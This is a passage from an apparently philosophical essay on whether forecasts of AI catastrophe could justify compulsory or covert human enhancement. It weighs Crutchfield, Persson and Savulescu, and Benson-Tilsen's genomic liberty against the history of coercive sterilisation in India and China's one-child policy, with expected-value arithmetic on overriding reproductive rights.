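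Even if the defence of the God Machine succeeds, it does not extend to compulsory reproductive enhancement. The machine stops a murderer from doing something he has no right to do, whereas a woman who refuses egg retrieval is not planning to harm anyone and has a right to refuse. Persson and Savulescu's point about kind people has a similar limit, since a person can be perfectly free after a treatment that the state had no right to force on her. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that the threat to freedom comes from the power that the enhancers hold over the enhanced. He draws on Philip Pettit's view that freedom means not being dominated by anyone.

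Persson and Savulescu defended compulsion again in 2013, but *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes their more recent work as having moved away from "this extreme position". In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they argue that people ought to use an effective means of becoming more moral if it is safe and not too costly. That duty falls on individuals, and it does not follow that a state may enforce it, just as a duty to be grateful to one's parents does not justify fining the ungrateful.

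### From compulsory to covert

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield took the argument further in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019). He assumes that moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. Crutchfield argues that if it should be compulsory, the authorities should administer it without telling anyone, perhaps in the water supply or along with childhood vaccines.

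Crutchfield defends secrecy by treating the programme as a public health measure. The usual principles for such measures require officials to use the least restrictive means that will work. If the programme were public, some people would refuse, and the state would have to fine, isolate or imprison them. A secret programme would need no penalties because nobody would know to refuse. It would also reach more people, and the rich could not buy their way out. Recipients would find it easier to regard their new motives as their own. Crutchfield concedes that secrecy is worse for transparency and solidarity, and probably for trust, and that exposure could destabilise a government, but he thinks utility, liberty, equality and fairness matter more.

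Suppose a state secretly ordered IVF clinics to implant whichever embryo had the highest predicted intelligence. The patients have already come for IVF, so nobody undergoes an extra procedure, and each child is in Nora's position and has little to complain about. By Crutchfield's reasoning, this would be better than an open mandate. Yet the state would be deceiving parents about one of the most personal decisions they will make. His way of counting restrictions misses that wrong because it treats a right as safe when its holder does not know it has been infringed. *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* argues that he overlooks two autonomy-based reasons to prefer an open programme, and questions whether compulsory moral enhancement is a public health matter at all.

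Crutchfield also hesitates over how likely the danger has to be. He says a 50 per cent chance of ultimate harm seems enough to start the programme and a 0.1 per cent chance seems too little. But he also says ultimate harm is indefinitely bad, so the burdens of an intervention could never outweigh the benefit of preventing it. Even counting only people alive now, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. If ultimate harm is indefinitely bad, a 0.1 per cent chance should be more than enough, so his hesitation suggests that he does not entirely trust this reasoning.

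In his 2019 paper, Crutchfield argues only that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He points out that readers who find covert enhancement unacceptable can conclude instead that it should not be compulsory. In his 2021 book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, he argues that it should be both compulsory and covert.

### The reductio

A critic can use the same kind of reasoning against the override argument. The critic grants its central rule for the sake of argument and derives something its supporters cannot accept:

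1. A state may infringe a right if the lives it expects to save outnumber the threshold for that right multiplied by the number of people affected.
2. By this rule, a small cut in the risk of extinction can justify infringing at least one right, such as an edited child's right against injury.
3. The rule covers every right that has a finite threshold.
4. A large enough cut in the risk therefore justifies compulsory embryo selection, a quota of enhanced children for every couple, or worse.
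5. Those policies are wrong.

The argument applies to anyone who concedes that enhancement would infringe a right and then cites the danger from AI to excuse it. It does not apply to people who defend embryo selection on the ground that it wrongs nobody, because they do not rely on the argument's first claim.

Suppose the example programme is voluntary, and compulsion would double its effect from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. Only the additional lives saved can count in favour of compulsion, since the state could save the rest without it. The number of additional lives saved per woman depends on whom the state compels.

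| Whom the state compels | Additional cut in the risk | Additional present lives saved per woman |
|---|---|---|
| A million women | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 |
| A million women, with the programme's four guessed factors doubled | 1 in 6,250 | 1.28 |
| 5,000 women chosen for their genes | 1 in 100,000 | 16 |

The last row describes a state that uses a genetic database to find the women whose embryos are likely to score highest, and gets the whole additional effect from them. If the threshold for forcing one woman through egg retrieval and pregnancy is ten lives saved, this programme meets it. A quota might also be justified. If each woman had to bear three enhanced children and the benefit rose in proportion, the state would save 48 lives per woman, which is enough unless three forced pregnancies are nearly five times as bad as one.

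### Where the argument could stop

Supporters of voluntary enhancement need a reason to reject the programme in the last row. The natural reason is that compulsion infringes a much weightier right than permission does, and is certain to infringe it. This difference is principled because it does not depend on how well the programme works. Sparrow's worry about domination supports the distinction, since the power to decide who must bear which children would be dangerous even if the people who held it were kind.

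But giving the right more weight only raises the threshold for overriding it. If the threshold were twenty lives instead of ten, the targeted programme would fail, but a somewhat more effective one would pass. The requirement defended in the discussion of the skier and the airliner is a firmer barrier. Under it, a grave infringement must have a substantial chance of success, based on evidence the victim could examine. An additional chance of 1 in 100,000 is nowhere near substantial. This requirement is also principled, because it concerns what the state owes to the woman it coerces.

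The requirement would not block every imaginable case. If compelling 5,000 women had a well-established 30 per cent chance of saving humanity, and nothing else would work, many people would reluctantly accept it. But the conclusion would then no longer seem absurd, so the reductio would no longer work.

Another reply is that overriding one right is not a step towards overriding the rest. Rights have different thresholds, so a benefit that justifies a subsidy can still be far too small to justify force. This reply is principled if the thresholds reflect how serious each infringement is, but not if someone sets them to get the verdict they want.

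It also needs a limit on how much benefit the state can count. If a state counts distant future generations, or treats extinction as indefinitely bad, the benefit will exceed any ordinary threshold, and the defender has to rely on the requirement of a substantial chance.

Many people would prefer to object that coercion does not work, which is sensible but depends on facts that could change. Women might hide pregnancies or emigrate, doctors might refuse to take part, and voters might turn against all enhancement, as the history of coercive birth control gives some reason to expect. The children might also resent why the state had them made and refuse to work on AI safety. But if compulsion doubles the effect when it succeeds, and a backlash would end the programme altogether, compulsion still has the higher expected effect unless the backlash is at least 50 per cent likely. An efficient police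 state could make a backlash less likely. Secrecy could too, so someone who objects to coercion only because people resist it has little to say against Crutchfield.

The last possible reason to stop short of compulsion is that voluntary use would be enough. Gibson argues this for moral enhancement because people take their behaviour from those around them, so the unenhanced would improve if most others volunteered. He may be too hopeful about a determined terrorist, but the reply is much stronger for intelligence. Moral enhancement has to reach the most dangerous people, who will not volunteer, whereas solving the alignment problem takes only enough brilliant people, whether or not their parents were willing. Persson and Savulescu's reason for compulsion therefore does not apply to intelligence.

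Even so, voluntary use might not produce enough children, and in the example compulsion doubles the effect by assumption. An enhanced adult might also be able to build dangerous AI. Persson and Savulescu's earlier argument would then also apply to a programme that created many such people, because a single reckless one could cause a catastrophe. A state might therefore want to make moral enhancement a condition of cognitive enhancement. Parents could refuse both, so this would be milder than a general mandate, but the state would be choosing the moral character of the cleverest people in the next generation.

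### Genomic liberty and genomic emancipation

Benson-Tilsen gives the fullest answer from a proponent to the fear of coercion. *The principle of genomic liberty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) proposes that parents have a right, against both the state and society, to choose their children's genomes. He compares this right to freedom of speech because it protects choices that other people may find distasteful or immoral. He singles out some liberties for stronger protection, including the liberty to choose genes in the hope that a child will contribute to other people's wellbeing, for example through scientific advances. This would cover parents who hope for an AI safety researcher.

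The most important safeguard against compulsion is what he calls a "very strong right" not to intervene. No law could require parents to use genetic technology or to alter any particular trait. He calls state compulsion an "egregious violation" of genomic liberty. He expects the right to come under pressure once the technology is safe and common, when many people will find it abhorrent to let a child inherit a preventable disease. He defends it as part of a political bargain, in which people who object to the technology tolerate its use by others in return for assurance that nobody will force it on them.

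His essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* (2026) explains why he thinks the state is so dangerous here. He traces the abuses of historical eugenics to the belief that some traits are good for everyone and that society should spread them. His alternative, genomic emancipation, lets parents decide on the child's behalf. Its four main ideals are distrust of the state, pluralism, respect for the privacy of reproduction, and the emancipation of the child. Under his norms, a state could give all parents vouchers for genetic services, but could not tie the vouchers to a particular result. The norms would therefore rule out a subsidy for intelligence as well as compulsion. He adds that if people could influence genes only by grievously interfering with reproduction, they "would have to find another way".

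Benson-Tilsen also warns that large social benefits tend to make coercion look justified, because people weigh a gain for the whole of society against the autonomy of one person. He adds that the collective in whose name people make such arguments may include future generations, and that a sense of urgency can lead people to set liberal principles aside. His warning applies to his own cause, because enhancement as a defence against AI is meant to benefit all of humanity, present and future, and its supporters think it is urgent.

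He can consistently reply that, although he hopes for the benefit, almost no amount of benefit to society justifies making anyone have certain genes. But a politician could rely on his account of the danger without accepting his account of rights.

One exception to his principle covers genomic choices with "extreme negative externalities", meaning extreme harm to other citizens. His example is a child whose parents make them more disagreeable than all but one person in a billion and less conscientious than all but one in 600. Such a child would probably be a psychopath. A state could try to use this exception to require enhancement. If the example programme involves 10,000 children and saves 80,000 lives in expectation, each child accounts for eight, so parents who refused would deprive the world of more expected lives than most murderers take.

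The principle need not be read this way, because parents who decline to enhance a child withhold a benefit rather than inflict a harm. Persson and Savulescu draw a similar line when they define harming someone as acting so that the person ends up worse off than without the action. Benson-Tilsen says in a comment on the essay that the state should intervene in genomic choices almost exclusively to prevent certain active changes. That description covers a ban on making psychopaths but not a duty to make geniuses. This reply depends largely on the moral difference between doing harm and failing to help, which strict consequentialists reject.

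The exception more obviously threatens enhancement itself. If cleverer people would on balance hasten AGI, by the same calculation each enhanced child could cause eight expected deaths, and the state could ban the parents' choice as an active change that endangers everyone. This is close to Persson and Savulescu's original fear. Benson-Tilsen would answer that an externality must be clear, probable and large before it can limit genomic liberty, and forecasts about enhanced children and AI are neither clear nor well established.

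Genomic liberty also has a gap, because it protects parents and, according to Benson-Tilsen, does not apply when a state makes children itself. A government that used donated eggs and artificial wombs would compel no parent, so it could raise a generation of researchers without infringing this right. He notes that the principle would not protect the government either, and that international bodies could restrict such a program as much as they liked. His distrust of the state is one reason for them to restrict it. The children could also object that nobody made them for their own sake.

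His safeguards are not absolute either. When a commenter objected that his norms left no effective way to stop parents from competing to have ever taller sons, he replied that he is "not an absolutist about genomic liberty". He suggested relying on strict professional standards in clinics, or perhaps a ban if 95 per cent of voters supported it. He also considers an exception to the right not to intervene, for children who would never be able to communicate that they were suffering, but leans towards rejecting it. He seems to be a threshold deontologist with a very high threshold, so no programme now in prospect would override his safeguards, though some imaginable programme might.

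### Whether the forecast can defeat only other people's rights

Someone like Benson-Tilsen, who treats parents' rights as nearly fixed, might still want the danger from AI to override other rights, such as an AI company's freedom to build what it likes, the public's supposed right in the human genome, or an edited child's right against injury. To be consistent, he needs a reason for treating parents' rights differently that does not simply favour the people he sympathises with.

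There is such a reason in the case of AI companies. Like hijackers, they are helping to create the danger, so a state that restrains them holds them responsible for their own conduct. A woman who declines to have an enhanced child has created no danger, and a state that compelled her would be using her to solve a problem other people caused. One can therefore support halting AI development because of the forecasts and still reject compulsory enhancement, however alarming the forecasts become.

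If parents have the right that Benson-Tilsen describes, the public has no general veto over their choices, and he can reject the public's claim to the genome without a forecast. If the public has a veto, he would have to explain why a chance of 1 in 100,000 overrides it but not the right of parents to refuse enhancement.

The child's claim is the hardest to set aside. A proponent could rightly say that a small risk of injury is easier to outweigh than a forced pregnancy. But Benson-Tilsen would let a state limit parents' choices only when harm is clear and probable, and a child injured by an edit could ask for equally good evidence that the edit was likely to help avert a catastrophe, which nobody has. His principle also lets the state ban choices that are clearly very unsafe, including large, untested alterations. Parents could still choose a safe edit because they fear AI, but a clinic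 could not use that fear to excuse an unsafe one.

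## Population forecasts and coercive birth control in India and China

India and China both forced people to have fewer children, partly because experts had forecast disaster if the population kept growing. No state has yet forced its citizens to have more intelligent children, but these campaigns are the best available evidence of what can happen when a government sets reproductive rights aside because of a forecast.

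### Famine forecasts and foreign pressure

The best-known forecast came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that the world death rate would rise substantially. The world's population was doubling about every 35 years, and he believed food production in poor countries was falling further behind each year.

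Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and to push other countries to control theirs. He endorsed William and Paul Paddock's proposal to triage hungry countries for food aid. The Paddocks thought India was probably beyond saving, in which case it would get no more aid. An Indian minister had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have sent helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments and pressed India to do it, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

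In his last chapter, he considered the possibility that he was wrong and answered with a version of Pascal's wager. If he was right, population control would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". The wager leaves out the harm to people the state sterilises by force. He also advised readers to answer anyone who claims a right to have as many children as they like by listing 15 other rights, including the rights to eat meat and to hunt and fish, and declaring victory by 15 to one.

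Other scientists were just as alarmed about overpopulation. In 1960, some predicted that it would end the world on November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed (DeGeurin, 2026).

India had a family planning programme long before Ehrlich wrote. An extract by the historian Gyan Prakash, published by Indian History Collective, uses Matthew Connelly's work on the history of population control to show that the effort to limit Indian families began as a global project. In 1965 the Indian planner Ashoka Mehta compared population policy to a war in which "some will get hurt", as quoted in Confluence, a New York University publication.

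Foreign governments and lenders encouraged this attitude. Sharpless's *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy* calls American policy from the 1960s exceptional because it explicitly aimed to change other countries' demographic structure. Capital Research Center, a conservative American advocacy group, says the World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation in the 1970s. It also says President Lyndon Johnson refused to send food until India agreed to offer incentives for sterilisation. This second claim probably overstates the connection between food aid and sterilisation, since Johnson also used food aid to press for changes in Indian farming.

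### India's sterilisation drive of 1975–77

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, after a court annulled her election. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press. According to *Birth Control*, The New York Sun's review of Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception*, her son Sanjay played a crucial role in the mass sterilisations that followed.

Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, used the archive of the official inquiry to study why family planning became so important during the Emergency. She argues that the government intended it as a technocratic fix for poverty, and that experts had already established the idea that a poor country must control its population before it can develop. Forecasts of famine were not the immediate reason for the campaign, but they helped to make coercion respectable. The Emergency removed the courts, newspapers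 and opposition politicians that might have stopped the campaign.

The retired chief justice J. C. Shah led that inquiry, and *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives its figures.

| Year | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 |
| 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

In the second year, Delhi carried out nearly five times its target number of sterilisations and Haryana more than four times. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, about one for every 6,000 operations, and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. Other deaths may have gone unreported. The totals for operations include volunteers. When a member of parliament asked whether government records separate voluntary operations from forced ones, the ministry gave no breakdown.

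Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that local officials met their quotas by rounding men up, withholding food rations and housing permits, and threatening people with the loss of their jobs. Many of the men who "consented" did so under this pressure, and the poor suffered most. Police also fired on people who resisted. Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* reports that more than a dozen people died in Old Delhi, where the authorities were also demolishing slums, and more than 50 in Muzaffarnagar.

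Some foreigners approved, including Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank. He said that "at long last" India was moving to address its population problem effectively, according to *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), an article in the Hindu nationalist magazine Organiser. Others at the time doubted the case for compulsion. *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the American magazine Commonweal, set conditions for compulsion, including that voluntary methods had been tried and had failed, and that the programme would treat all castes and classes fairly. The article found it "by no means evident" that India had given voluntary measures a fair chance.

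Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost heavily. Sterilisations then fell sharply, and politicians avoided the subject for years. When the programme recovered, it concentrated on women, although the operation is safer and cheaper for men. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 national survey that put female sterilisation at 36 per cent and male sterilisation at 0.3 per cent. Coercion therefore damaged the voluntary programme that might have achieved the same aim.

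### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China was already forcing couples to limit their families in the 1970s. Under its "later, longer, fewer" campaign, officials told them to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, describe local workers who kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they had abortions. Officials threatened to deny extra children the household registration needed for rations and schooling. Births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.8 by the end of the decade.

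Song Jian, a missile scientist, produced the forecast that helped justify a stricter limit. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in the control of machine systems, whose mentor had been Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Marketplace (2010), citing the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child*, reports that he "wowed" the audience at important population meetings with computer projections.

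In 1980, Song and a colleague projected that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women continued to have three children each (Goodkind, 2017, *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*). About 2.1 births per woman keep a population steady, so at three births each generation is roughly 1.4 times as large as the last. Song's group also claimed that China's ideal population a century later would be 700 million or less. China already had about a billion people, so women would have to average closer to one child than two to reach that figure.

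The arithmetic was reasonable, but there was little reason to assume that fertility would stay the same for 70 years when it had just halved in ten and was already below three. The ideal population of 700 million was also partly a judgement about how people should live, which could not be calculated.

*Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) argues that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for warning about the limits to growth, and persuaded China's leaders that one child per family was the only option. Whyte, Wang and Cai give the projections a smaller role. They note that the leaders were considering a one-child limit by 1978 and wanted faster growth in income per person, so Song's work gave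 them a scientific reason for a policy they already favoured. If this account is right, better forecasting alone would not have prevented the policy.

In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Most rural couples could later have a second child if their first was a girl, but couples who exceeded their quota typically faced penalties of two to seven years' income. Coercion continued for decades, and in 2012 Feng Jianmei was forced to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy. China ended the one-child limit in 2015.

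China also had an option that would have restricted people's rights much less severely. Goodkind cites a 1985 study by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh, which found that a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s | Wrong: there were famines, but on nothing like this scale, and the world death rate fell |
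| India will probably be unable to feed itself | Wrong: within about a decade it was nearly self-sufficient in staple grains |
| Population will grow rapidly in poor countries | Right: India grew from 548 million people in 1971 to 683 million in 1981 |
| China will pass 3 billion by 2050 at three births per woman | Never tested, because fertility fell below two |

India's population grew by about a quarter in the decade of the sterilisation drive, but the country did not run out of food. New varieties of wheat and rice, irrigation, fertiliser and guaranteed prices for farmers raised harvests far more than Ehrlich had expected. Even if he had been right about famine, sterilisation would have come too late to prevent it. If each of the 8.1 million operations in 1976–77 had prevented one birth by 1981, India would have had only about 1.2 per cent fewer people to feed, all of them small children.

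Ehrlich's death in March 2026 revived debate about his record. Population Connection (2026), an organisation he co-founded, quotes his reply that humanity had not solved the population problem but financed it "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". This is partly right, because intensive farming has depleted India's groundwater and more people produce more emissions. But climate change is not the famine he predicted for the 1970s, and the countries with the fastest-growing populations have mostly had low emissions per person. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticises a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a visionary without mentioning his support for forced sterilisation.

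It is harder to say how much China's fertility would have fallen without coercion. Chinese officials claim that birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai trace this number to an official study that drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it. The line gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998. In 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, the average had fallen to about 22 by then. China also grew richer much faster than those countries, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further.

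Goodkind used the same 16 countries to estimate that without any birth limits since 1970, China would have had 520 million more people in 2015. He attributes 400 million of that difference to the one-child programme. When he compares China with Vietnam instead, which had a milder two-child policy, he gets a total of 360 million. His figures include the descendants that people who were never born would have had. In reply to the argument about economic growth, he compares countries at similar incomes and finds that China's very low fertility arrived two or three decades early.

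Goodkind makes a good case that coercion had a large effect, though the share due to the one-child limit depends heavily on the comparison used. But a smaller population was only a means of avoiding disaster. On his highest estimate, China would have had about 1.9 billion people in 2015 without coercion, and nobody has shown they would have starved. Officials who count births prevented as lives saved assume the forecast was correct.

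### The case for never overriding reproductive rights

Someone who cares only about consequences could conclude from this history that governments should treat reproductive rights as absolute. A consequentialist can judge rules rather than individual acts, by asking which rule would produce the best results if real officials, with their biases and incentives, followed it.

Officials tend to overestimate emergencies, particularly when an emergency gives them more power. Coercion is certain to cause harm, but it brings a benefit only if the danger is real and the policy works. A rule with exceptions is also easy to misuse, because the same officials decide when an exception applies. India set targets for the states, and several states competed to exceed them.

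Suppose nine alarms in ten are false and officials cannot tell which one is true. Each time they override reproductive rights, they coerce ten million people, roughly the number sterilised in India over the two years. If coercing one person is a hundredth as bad as a death, each campaign does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, and responding to all ten alarms does as much harm as a million.

If coercion always prevented the one real catastrophe, overriding rights every time would be worthwhile when that catastrophe would kill more than a million people. If coercion works only one time in ten, the threshold rises to ten million. For a catastrophe that would kill five million, never overriding rights results in five million deaths. Overriding them every time does harm equivalent to 5.5 million deaths, because the coercion counts as one million and the catastrophe still kills 4.5 million on average.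 For a catastrophe that would kill 20 million, the totals are 20 million for never overriding and 19 million for always overriding, so overriding is better.

In general, let *C* be the harm of one campaign, *f* the share of alarms that are true, and *s* the chance that coercion prevents a real catastrophe that milder measures would not have prevented. Overriding rights has better results on average when the catastrophe would kill more than

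*C* / (*f* × *s*)

people. The table also shows what happens if the power to override rights tempts officials to raise ten times as many alarms, so that only one in a hundred is true.

| Chance that coercion works | Deaths needed if 1 alarm in 10 is true | Deaths needed if 1 alarm in 100 is true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1% | 100 million | 1 billion |
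| 0.1% | 1 billion | 10 billion, more than everyone alive |

Treating a forced sterilisation as a hundredth as bad as a death is a guess, and anyone who thinks it is a tenth as bad would have to multiply every figure by ten. Even then, a famine that killed 300 million people would justify coercion if one warning in ten were correct and coercion worked a tenth of the time. The argument against the Indian campaign therefore depends less on the number of false alarms than on how little sterilisation could do about a famine that was forecast to be only a few years away.

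### Extinction and the missing true alarms

An absolute rule is much harder to defend on these grounds when the danger is extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, a campaign of this size would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. That is only slightly more than the example programme cuts it. A one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing extinction would be worth 800 such campaigns. A consequentialist who would never override reproductive rights must therefore believe either that coercion would hardly ever help or that officials would raise a huge number of false alarms.

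Even if the rule allowed an exception only for extinction, that exception would have covered Ehrlich's warning that without population control "mankind will breed itself into oblivion". Officials who knew that only extinction counted would also have a reason to describe every danger as a threat of extinction.

The record of past alarms is also biased, because nobody would survive to record an extinction alarm that proved true, whereas people survive famines and can count them afterwards. If humanity faced ten alarms, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, it would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Any survivors would find that every alarm in their history had been false. People in a perfectly safe world would find the same, so a perfect record of false alarms is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

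Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the guns were not loaded. Even if they are right, surviving ten times would not rule out a serious risk. Historians can reduce the bias by studying disasters that stopped short of extinction, and by asking whether the danger behind each alarm was real, not only whether humanity survived.

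People may also wrongly count an alarm as false because somebody acted on it. Chemists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. According to Ehrlich, India's government predicted in 1959 that food production would fall seriously short in 1965–66, and India did suffer shortages in those years. It then invested heavily in agriculture. If three alarms in ten were real and people averted two of them, the true share is 30 per cent, but counting only the disasters that happened gives 10 per cent. If coercion always works, the number of threatened deaths needed to justify it then falls from a million to about 333,000.

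These examples are a reason to take warnings seriously, but they do not support coercing parents. Governments saved the ozone layer by regulating chemicals, and India grew more food. In the formula, *s* includes only what coercion adds to measures like these. Population alarmists usually erred by treating a real problem as proof that their remedy was necessary.

### Compulsion and voluntary enhancement

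This argument supports banning compulsory enhancement much more clearly than banning voluntary enhancement. When couples can refuse, they avoid most of the certain harm, and officials have no quota to meet. *C* may be close to zero for embryo selection, but for editing it includes the risk of injury to the child, so acting on a false alarm can still do harm even if every parent is willing.

A ban on enhancement would also give the state more control over which children people may have, so the abuses in India and China are poor evidence for one. Anyone who concludes from the two campaigns that the state should never interfere with people's decisions about having children has a reason to oppose such a ban, unless it protects someone else, such as a child whom an unsafe edit would injure.

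It is less clear whether subsidies are coercive. India offered rewards for sterilisation, but its officials also withheld rations, housing permits and jobs from people who refused. Even a modest payment can be hard for a hungry family to decline. To promote enhancement without repeating this history, a government could pay for the procedure itself, keep other benefits separate and set no targets for clinics. It would also need newspapers and courts free to expose abuses.

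### How AI forecasts compare

Forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on less data than the population forecasts did. Demographers could count births and deaths every year, and Song's projection followed from a stated assumption that anyone could check. AI forecasters have no similar measurements and disagree far more widely. If people with good data could be so wrong about famine, a government should be more cautious about coercing anyone because of a forecast about AI.

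On the other hand, Ehrlich was wrong largely because he underestimated technology, and better technology removed the danger. Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI, but faster progress in AI may bring the danger closer. So the failed famine forecasts are no reason to think that AI is safe. Many of the people warning about AI also build it, and they know more about it than Song knew about families.

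Sterilisation in 1976 came too late to prevent a famine in the 1970s, just as enhancing children now would come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe in the 2030s. Ehrlich thought it pointless to worry about breeding for intelligence during an emergency. He wrote that better homes, schools and diets could raise intelligence within one generation, while genetic change from differences in who had children would take perhaps five generations to shift the average by a few points. Modern embryo selection is faster, but still too slow for an emergency.

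The two dangers also have different sources. Population growth results from the decisions of hundreds of millions of couples, so a government determined to stop it quickly had to interfere with families. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so a government can regulate them without telling anyone which children to have.
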